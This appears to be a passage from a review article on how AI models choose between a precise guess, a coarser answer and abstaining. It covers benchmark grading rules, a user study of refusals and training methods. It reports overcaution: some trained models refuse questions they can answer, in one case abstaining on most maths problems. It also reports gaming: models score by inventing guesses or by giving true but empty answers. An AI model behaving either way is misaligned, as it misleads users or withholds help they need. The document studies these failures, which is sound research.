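| Asker | Confidence minimum | Coarsest useful answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz player, with no penalty for errors | 0 | Day | My best guess is 14 March 1931 |
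| Biographer drafting a chapter | 0.80 | Year | In 1931, but I don't know the day |
| Clerk filling in an official form | 0.99 | Day | I don't know the day |

The quiz player gets no points for the year alone and loses none for a wrong guess, so the model should guess. For the biographer, the day and the month are too doubtful, but the year is both certain enough and specific enough. If the biographer needed to be 95% sure, only the decade would be certain enough, and it would be too vague. The model would then have to abstain or say that the year is probably 1931.

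The clerk needs an exact date, and the model's confidence in its best guess is far below the minimum. A guess could do harm because a full date would complete the form and give the clerk no reason to check it. Answering "1931" avoids this problem because the form would still be incomplete.

An answer that is too coarse for the user's main purpose may still be precise enough for the next step. The year suggests which register of births the clerk could search first, even though it doesn't complete the form. The model could therefore say that it doesn't know the day but that the record is probably from 1931.

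### How users react to refusals

The rule assumes that "I don't know" is better than an answer that fails either minimum, but users may not agree. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 adults in the United States rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had prepared correct and false answers in advance, and the replies appeared on screen as if the system were typing them.

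One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. The other groups also saw two or four refusals, which read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. Some of these groups also saw a brief reason for the refusal, either that the system had found too little information or that it had found conflicting information.

In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They did notice a difference in quality, rating false answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy than correct ones on a five-point scale.

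| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with refusals, no reason given | Satisfaction with refusals, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 out of 5 | 1.91 out of 5 |
| Four | 1.24 out of 5 | 1.41 out of 5 |

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. People didn't rate the system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. Participants with a stronger dislike of uncertainty saw less difference in accuracy between correct and false answers, so the people who most want a definite answer may also be more easily misled by a false one.

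These ratings measure how people feel about a reply when they read it, which may differ from how well it serves them. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and didn't have to act on the answers. A clerk who later learned a form contained an invented date might well wish the model had refused. Yaniv and Foster described this problem of timing. Because of it, a company that relies on immediate ratings could favour invented answers.

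The refusals in the study also gave the user no useful information. Nahar and colleagues didn't test replies such as "In 1931, but I don't know the day", so their results can't show whether people would like these more than a false date. They cite earlier research in which brief refusals frustrated users more than informative ones, which suggests that partial answers would do better than flat refusals. The preference for "140 to 150" countries over "50 to 300" doesn't show that users would still choose the false date, because a range that wide is nearly useless, while a year of birth often isn't. Goren and colleagues used another language model to compare original answers with less precise ones, so their results don't show what people prefer either.

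### Asking how much precision the user needs

If the model can't tell whether it is talking to a biographer or a clerk, it could ask, "Do you need the exact date, or is the year enough?" This is worthwhile only if the reply would change what the model does next. It wouldn't if the model knows the exact date and can give it, or if it doesn't know even the decade and so has no useful answer for either person.

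Asking how precise a date the user needs can also mislead, because it implies that the model could supply the exact one. A clerk who asks for the exact date and then learns that the model can't supply it has wasted time, and may be more annoyed than if this had been clear from the start.

It is usually better to give the coarser answer and offer to look for the rest: "She was born in 1931. I don't know the exact day, but I can search for a record if you need it." The biographer can use the year immediately, and the clerk knows what is missing.

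Suppose a search takes five minutes, a user takes ten seconds to answer a question, and one user in ten needs the full date. The average delay per user would be:

- 300 seconds if the model always searches
- 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 40 seconds if it asks every user first
- 0.1 × (10 + 300) = 31 seconds if it gives the year and offers to search.

Asking every user first is nearly as quick on average as giving the year and offering to search, but it makes nine in ten users answer an unnecessary question.

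Asking first makes more sense when the model has to act before the user can see and correct its answer, for instance if it is filling in the form itself. It also makes sense when one question can save a lot of work. If someone wants a table of 500 botanists' dates of birth, the model can ask whether years are enough, which may avoid hundreds of searches for exact days.

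## How grading schemes treat guesses, abstentions and less precise answers

Developers can't ask every user how precise an answer needs to be, so they usually judge a model by its scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with an answer key. The grading rule determines whether the best response to a question about someone's birthday is an invented date, only the year ("1931") or "I don't know". The rule affects how models are trained as well as how they rank, because developers choose training data and methods partly by which ones raise the scores.

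### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

The most common rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. When a question asks for Halloran's date of birth, "14 March 1931" scores 0.15 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing also scores higher than abstaining when the question asks for the year (0.90) or the decade (0.98).

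Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes, as long as the number of possible responses is finite. One of the responses must be correct, so at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. Even a model that knew nothing about Halloran would gain an average of 1/365 of a point by naming a random day of the year.

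Under this rule, a less precise answer such as "1931" scores no better than an abstention, because it doesn't match a key that contains the full date. If the grader accepted any true answer instead, vaguer answers would score higher. "The 1930s" would score 0.98 on average, and "some time in the last thousand years" would score almost a full point. Right-or-wrong grading therefore favours either invented detail or extreme vagueness, depending on how much precision the grader requires.

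*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no reward for abstaining. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where picking at random among four options gets a quarter of the marks on average. A random answer to an open question is almost never right, so guessing helps only if the model has some relevant knowledge.

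Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that four prominent leaderboards featured in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice exams without that option and SWE-bench, a programming test in which admitting uncertainty scores the same as a faulty repair. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly wrong answer.

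The review covered only the tests behind headline scores. One of the larger collections from the same leaderboards includes a social bias test where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. For example, one question is who probably planted a bomb when the only evidence is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene.

### How SimpleQA fixes the grain

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, avoids disputes about precision by specifying in each question how precise the answer should be. Its writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". This gives each question a single correct answer, but SimpleQA therefore can't test how precisely a model chooses to answer a narrow question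 such as "When was Halloran born?"

The grader marks an answer correct if it contains everything in the key and incorrect if it contradicts the key, even with a hedge such as "I think". Anything else counts as not attempted. If the question asks for Halloran's date of birth, "1931" counts as not attempted when the year is right and as incorrect when it is wrong. If the grader deducts 1 point for an error and the year has a 90% chance of being right, the expected score for "1931" is 0.90 × 0 − 0.10 × 1 = −0.10. This is slightly worse than the 0 for "I don't know", because giving only the year can lose a point but can't earn one.

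Graders need some tolerance for numerical answers. SimpleQA's grader accepts a number that agrees with the key to the key's last significant figure. If the key is "120k", it accepts 124,000, rejects 113,000 and treats "more than 50,000" as no attempt. The tolerance therefore depends on how the person who wrote the key rounded it. SimpleQA Verified, a later revision by Google researchers, instead includes an acceptable range in the key for numerical answers.

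Separating errors from abstentions makes it possible to see what plain accuracy hides. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy favours o4-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. SimpleQA also has an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals

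F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions).

GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, gets an F-score of 0.23, and o4-mini gets 0.21. But the F-score still rewards many poor guesses. An extra attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top, so it raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which is about 12% for GPT-5-mini. A guess at Halloran's birthday, with a 15% chance of being right, would therefore raise GPT-5-mini's score on average.

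### Stating the rules in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question includes the scores for errors and abstentions. The model can then guess when errors aren't penalized and hold back when they are, as a student would in exams with different marking rules. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

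Their main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces fabrication. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained.

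The table shows average scores without and then with the check.

| Model | No penalty, rules unstated | No penalty, rules stated | Penalty of 1, rules unstated | Penalty of 1, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
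| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the usual test, with no penalty for errors and no stated rules, the check lowered every model's score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it prevented many errors. When the rules were stated, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty.

The two improvements have different causes. With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the prompt didn't mention the rules, so the penalty alone was enough to make caution worthwhile. With no penalty and the rules stated, the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which explains how accuracy could rise. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt a check to the rules, but it doesn't show that abstaining improves accuracy.

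Stating the rules also changed the scores even when no check was used. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 once the prompt asked for its best guess. An ordinary benchmark therefore partly measures which rules a model has learned to assume. Without the check, all four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 with the rules stated, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

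Telling a model how it will be graded shows whether it can adjust its caution, but not how cautious it will be in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes tests that don't state the scoring rules more realistic. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) runs such a test on systems that look up documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. The result measures the caution customers actually get, although a system may do badly simply because its developer had a different threshold in mind.

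### AA-Omniscience and a fixed penalty

The most prominent test with a built-in penalty comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, from law to software. The score is

100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. According to the prompt, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but the model isn't told how much better. The model must also give only the answer, with no explanation, which leaves it little room to hedge.

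AA-Omniscience's questions, like SimpleQA's, specify how precise the answer should be. An example in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asks for the year a philosopher introduced a certain phrase. But AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for an answer that is accurate and nearly complete but has the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" is partially correct. The scoring formula gives partially correct answers zero points, so "25" scores the same as "I don't know".

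The grader's instructions don't distinguish consistently between coarse answers and wrong ones. Under them, "1.5" is incorrect when the key is software version 1.5.0, even though they describe that answer as correct but incomplete. They are also inconsistent about extra detail. "100.2 million" is correct for a key of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a key of 28 million. If a question asked for Halloran's day of birth, a true "1931" could therefore score at most 0, and might score −1 if the grader didn't think it nearly complete.

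Guesses marked as guesses also get no credit if the model first says it doesn't know the answer. In one sample reply, the model says it isn't aware who proposed a famous thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader counts the reply as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. The reply gives the user two names to check, but it scores no more than "I don't know" would.

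When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest of 36 models, with 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues called this a limitation and suggested that a later version could deduct half a point for an error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third.

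Models have since improved so much that a model can no longer score competitively by refusing every question. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so models have probably improved more than these figures suggest.

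A score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no answer or a partial one to the other 9%. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. This works out at about 57% (12/21) for Claude Fable 5.2. It was about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, although that model answered about 31% of all questions wrongly. The newer model makes far fewer errors because it knows far more, not because it is better at holding back when it doesn't know. This fits Yona, Geva and Matias's argument that models have become more accurate mainly by learning facts, though the two tests used different questions.

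Not every recent model follows this pattern. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Its low rate shows why this measure means little on its own, since a model can keep it low by abstaining from nearly everything.

Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so it can favor a model that abstains less and makes more errors. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy was higher, but its score after deducting errors was slightly lower.

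Error rates have also begun to count towards headline scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the company's main index of model ability, and gives 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%. This partly answers the complaint that separate hallucination tests have little influence, but combining the two measures can produce an odd result.

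Suppose a model gets 2,370 of the 3,000 questions right and 360 wrong, roughly as Claude Fable 5.2 did, and abstains on the other 270. If it instead answered 100 of those 270 correctly, its higher accuracy would add 0.33 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 68%, taking away 0.54 points, because the same 360 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Its index score would therefore fall by 0.21 points, even though it gave 100 more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The simpler score, correct minus incorrect, doesn't have this flaw because it rises with each extra correct answer.

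### Giving credit for coarser answers

None of these rules gives a model a reason to answer "1931" instead of "I don't know" when the question asks for the day. Yona and colleagues addressed this with GRANOLA, the scoring method behind GRANOLA-EQ. The answer key lists correct answers from the most precise to the least, and the grader finds the most precise one that the model's answer matches. If that is number i on the list, the answer's informativeness is

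exp(−λ(i − 1)).

The first answer on the list always earns 1, and each later answer earns a fixed fraction of the previous answer's score. A larger λ makes the scores fall faster. Errors and abstentions both earn 0.

Suppose the list for Halloran contains the day, month, year and decade. Multiplying each answer's informativeness by its probability gives these expected scores, for three values of λ that Yona and colleagues use to illustrate the formula:

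| Answer | Probability | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1931 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| March 1931 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1931 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| The 1930s | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Giving the year scores best at the two lower values of λ. At λ = 1, a correct year earns so little that guessing the exact day scores best again. Giving the decade would score best if λ were below about 0.09. Nothing about Halloran or the user changes between the columns, so whoever sets λ decides which answer scores best.

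Counting steps on a list also treats very different losses of detail as equal. In GRANOLA-EQ, the answers for Fiona Lewis's birthplace go from the town of Westcliff-on-Sea to the county of Essex, while those for August von Hayek's child go from Friedrich Hayek to "an economist". Each is one step, but the second loses nearly all the detail. An answer's value also depends on which levels are listed. If Halloran's list left out the month, the year would move from third place to second and its value would rise from 0.55 to 0.74 at λ = 0.3.

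### Measuring how much an answer rules out

Ellinger and Groh replace the count of steps with a measure of how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they start from a period of 1,000 years and treat a day as the finest useful answer. An answer that covers a period of w years has a gain of

G = log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 × 365).

A year has w = 1, so its gain is log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A day has a gain of 1, a month 0.73, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. For places, the gain depends on how many of the 1,092 cities in the data remain possible. Naming the country leaves 32 on average and has a gain of 0.51, about half that of naming the city.

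A correct answer scores its gain, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 at any grain. If p is the probability that an answer is right and L is the penalty for an error, the expected score is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

With a penalty of 1, the four possible answers about Halloran score:

- day: 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 = −0.70
- month: 0.30 × 0.73 − 0.70 = −0.48
- year: 0.90 × 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.39
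- decade: 0.98 × 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.33

The year scores best, followed by the decade, abstaining and the exact date. If the penalty rises to 3, the year's score falls to 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19 and the decade's only to 0.35 − 0.06 = 0.29, so the decade becomes the best answer. It overtakes the year at a penalty of about 1.65. As the penalty rises, then, a less precise answer becomes the best choice before abstaining does, which is what proponents of less precise answers want.

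The formula also requires more confidence for vaguer answers, because they carry less information. Answering is better than abstaining only if p is above L/(L + G), which is the usual confidence threshold when G is 1. With a penalty of 1, a model should be more than 50% sure before it gives a day, 65% for a year, 74% for a decade and 85% for a century.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can determine which of two models looks better. Ellinger and Groh trained a small model, Ministral 3 3B, to match the precision of its answers to its confidence, then tested it on where well-known people were born and died. On a scale where 100 means that every answer is correct and names the city, training raised the model's score from −12 to 5 with a penalty of 1, but lowered it from 44 to 11 when the same answers were graded with no penalty. The trained model made fewer errors but gave a smaller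 amount of correct information, so whether it improved depends on how much harm an error does.

### Earning points with vague answers

If coarse answers can earn credit, a model may learn to give answers that are true but uninformative. Yona and colleagues tried to keep trivial answers, such as "Earth" for a birthplace, out of GRANOLA-EQ, but a few remain. Their answer key accepts "a music label" for the question of which music label represents Sarah Buxton. At λ = 0.3, repeating those words from the question would earn 0.74 points.

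Ellinger and Groh tested such replies by writing a fixed sentence, such as "was written by an author" or "was married to someone", for each of four kinds of question and comparing these sentences with the answers of four models. A correct answer beat a wrong one or an abstention, and the more precise of two correct answers won.

The fixed sentences beat the original models in 75% to 93% of comparisons. After the models were trained to adjust their precision, the sentences still won 48% to 64% of comparisons and lost only about a third. The sentences can't be wrong, so a model beats them only by giving a correct answer with more detail. This rule only ranks pairs of answers, so "an author" earns one win against a wrong name, just as the right name would, even though it tells the user very little.

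Scoring answers by how much information they give makes vagueness much less rewarding. When Ellinger and Groh reduced every date from another small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, to its century, accuracy rose from 14% to 87%. The model's score on the same 100-point scale, with a penalty of 1 for errors, rose from −74 to 3. The rise was large because so many of the exact dates had been wrong, but the final score was still low because a correct century earns few points.

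But the measure depends on what the scorer assumes the user already knows. If someone asks on what day in 1931 Halloran was born, "1931" only repeats the question, yet a scale that starts from a range of 1,000 years would give it 0.54 points. The scale should start from the year in the question, so that this answer gets 0 points.

Guessable answers create a subtler version of the same problem, because Ellinger and Groh's formula treats every city as equally likely at the start and so gives a correct guess as much credit as knowledge. Yona and colleagues note that someone could answer "Russia" just because a name sounds Russian. If the name alone makes Russia 60% likely, a correct "Russia" removes only log₂(1/0.6), or 0.7 bits, of uncertainty, compared with 7.6 bits if Russia were one of 195 equally likely countries. A fairer score would subtract the score a model could get using only the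 question's wording and the name, though estimating that for every question would take much more work.

### Choosing the weights

Even a perfect measure of information wouldn't show how useful an answer is. Halloran's year of birth rules out the same number of days for the biographer and for the clerk with the official form, but only the biographer can use it. If an error loses 1 point, "1931" has an expected score of −0.10 for the clerk, who needs the exact day, so the model should abstain. The same answer has an expected score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the biographer, who needs only the year. The formula gives 0.39, which matches neither score. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their fixed penalty and equal starting probabilities don't account for these differences.

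An open rubric could state the points for each level of precision as well as the penalty for an error. A question might offer 1 point for Halloran's exact date of birth, 0.5 for the year and 0 for abstaining, and deduct 1 for any error. The best reply would then be "1931", which has a 90% chance of being right and so an expected score of 0.35. If the year were worth only 0.1 points, its expected score would be 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, and the model should abstain. Asking the same question with different point values would test whether a model adjusts its precision to what the user needs, just as Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust their caution to the penalty.

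Users don't state such values any more often than they state penalties. A more realistic test would describe the situation, such as a clerk filling in a form, and leave the model to work out how useful a year would be and how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar test of whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, though they note that different harms are hard to assess.

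## Training models to match precision to knowledge

A scoring rule can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Most research of this kind teaches a model only to answer or abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely. Suppose one attempt is an abstention and the rest are wrong. Under a right-or-wrong reward, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. It would become less likely if the other attempts were correct, because it would then score below average.

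Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents that might contain the answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the three-way reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by about four points. The loss can be greater when the model has to rely on memory. For Qwen2.5-7B without documents, errors across four question sets fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

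*TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward sets the confidence threshold at 50% for every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes changing the penalty to suit the task, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Under Chow's rule, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

### When models learn to refuse too much

Training can also make a model abstain from questions it could answer. An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to any question it can't answer. Wei and colleagues' version counted a question as one the model couldn't answer if it got the question wrong in all 256 attempts. They tested the trained model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model had solved 83.0% of the problems before training, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained from 91.3%. The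 model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%.

Rewards can cause the same problem. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A correct answer always scored 1 and a wrong answer −1, but they varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

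| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite correct | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Granite's starting accuracy helps explain why it stopped answering. It got 46.8% of the questions right before training, so answering everything would have scored about −0.06 points per question, less than the 0 or 0.3 it could get by always abstaining. Qwen started at 67.5% and would have scored 0.35 by answering everything, slightly more than by always abstaining. The tests used only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

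A model that answered only the questions it was likely to get right would score higher than one that always abstained. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why training may not find this policy. The size of each update to the model's probability of answering, p, is proportional to p(1 − p). When most answers lose points, training lowers p for all questions, including those the model can answer correctly, because the same parameters control the decision for all of them. As p approaches zero, the updates become too small to raise it again.

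Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull shrinks by the same factor. The average reward rises towards zero as the model gives fewer wrong answers, so the training appears to be working. In one experiment, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The proof covers simplified models and doesn't extend to ordinary language models.

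Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel out the size of the penalty a developer chose for wrong answers. The algorithm divides each answer's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the model abstains seven times out of eight and gives one wrong answer, that answer's adjusted score is about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. One correct answer among seven abstentions gets about +2.65. A model that rarely answers therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer set the penalty to require 90%.

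They recommend training the model to always give both an answer and a confidence, using a calibration reward such as the one from Damani and colleagues, and applying the threshold only after training.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep abstention as an option but change what training maximises:

(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)).

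Here c, between 0 and 1, is the value of an abstention. If the model never gives a correct answer, the first term falls to minus infinity, so always abstaining can't be the best policy. The drawback is that the formula also favors some guessing on questions the model can't answer reliably. If attempts at Halloran's day of birth succeed 15% of the time and c is 0.8, the formula is highest when the model guesses about 24% of the time.

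Arora and colleagues trained each model at five levels of caution, which the prompt described in words. On AIME, a mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The approach may work less well for birthdays, because a model can detect that a calculation is going badly but may produce a false date as easily as a true one.

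### Leaving the decision to a separate estimator

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the answering model doesn't need to learn when to abstain, because a separate program can estimate how likely each answer is to be right and withhold those below a threshold.

They compared this approach with TruthRL when both answered the same share of questions, since any system can reduce its errors by answering less. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined. An estimator based on agreement between repeated attempts withheld answers that were wrong 84.6% of the time. An estimator based on token probabilities did much worse, as only 59.5% of the answers it withheld were wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall than the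 original model with the better estimator, but only because its training had also improved its answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model only to answer correctly, then used a small classifier of its internal activity to decide which answers to withhold. At the same answer rates, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The improvement came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, the average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

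A separate estimator is easier to adjust because its threshold can be changed without retraining. With a low threshold, it could show a quiz player the guess at Halloran's birthday, and with a high one it could withhold that guess from a clerk. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Other studies found larger effects. The same change raised abstention from 15.4% to 33.7% in Wei and colleagues' tests, and Jha and colleagues' Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining.

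*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B and reports that it is still unclear which is better for a given model and computing budget. Both approaches can withhold a less precise answer along with the precise one. For example, an estimator that withholds "14 March 1931" also withholds the year, unless someone has it score "1931" as a separate answer.

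### One question with a missing fact

Sometimes a model recognises that it can't answer a question but guesses anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) studied questions that leave out necessary information. One gives the rate for a payphone call after the sixteenth minute, but not before it, and asks for the cost of a 36-minute call. Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that something was missing from nearly four in five such questions. In 42.7% of those cases, it still gave an unsupported answer.

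Li and Gu trained the model on the payphone question alone. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model, given two extra sentences telling it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. The model being trained received only the question and learned to match the teacher's word choices. After ten updates, it correctly handled 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, including ones about history and science, up from 47.0%. The share of cases in which it detected a gap but answered anyway fell to 4.5%.

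When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and repeated the training, the gain disappeared, and the model handled only 45.8% of unanswerable questions correctly. So the improvement depended on the rate being missing from the question, not on payphones, arithmetic or extra training. Five short examples without mathematics also worked, but less well on average.

The training reduced correct answers to answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model wrongly abstained from 3.2% of them, compared with none before. The method also requires a model that already abstains when told it may, and it applies only to underspecified questions. "On what day was Ines Halloran born?" is fully specified, so nothing missing from the question would lead a model to abstain if it recalled a false date.

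### Whether training examples teach guessing

If models can recognise some gaps in their knowledge, their training may have taught them to answer anyway. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) attributes this to the examples used to teach models to follow instructions, because nearly all of them pair a question with a specific answer.

They tested Llama 2 7B on questions about supplied passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. The model could respond "Not Provided".

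| Training | Correct when the passage has the answer | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Trained to reject unanswerable questions | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| Then trained on ordinary questions and answers | 77.0% | 20.9% |

The last row is the best evidence for the claim. Further training on answerable questions undid the abstention training and left the model worse at abstaining than it was originally. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to CRAG questions without supplying documents. Its abstention rate fell from 15.4% to zero and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%.

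"Specific" here means that there is a definite answer rather than none. A set of examples that answered every question with a year or a country might teach guessing just as well, so these results don't show that precise examples cause false precision. It is still plausible that they do, because if every "when" question in the training examples is answered with a full date, a model may learn to give one even when it knows only the year. Yona and colleagues suspected something similar when ChatGPT kept giving full dates for Mark Bils's birthday. Testing this would require two sets of examples that differ only in how precise the answers are.

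### InFact: training on more precise answers

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, deal with the opposite problem, a model that gives a vague answer although it knows a more precise one. Their 3,000 training questions each have a list of correct answers, ordered from the most informative to the least. In the first stage of training, the model answers each question and learns from one of three responses:

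- If its answer is correct but not the most informative, it trains on an answer one level higher.
- If its answer is already at the top level, it skips the question.
- If its answer is wrong, it trains on "I don't know".

In the second stage, a correct answer at level j of the list earns 1/√j points, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses 1. The full method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ questions from 61.1% to 74.8%, counting correct answers at any level, and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. Training only on the most informative answers raised accuracy to 71.5% and informativeness to 58.0. The full method also improved both scores for the other four models Cohen and colleagues report on.

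The reward doesn't always favour precision, although it is meant to. If the four levels were the day, month, year and decade of Halloran's birth, "1931" would earn an average of 0.42 points (0.90/√3 − 0.10) and "the 1930s" would earn 0.47 (0.98/√4 − 0.02). The extra reward for a correct year is too small to make up for the greater chance of a penalty.

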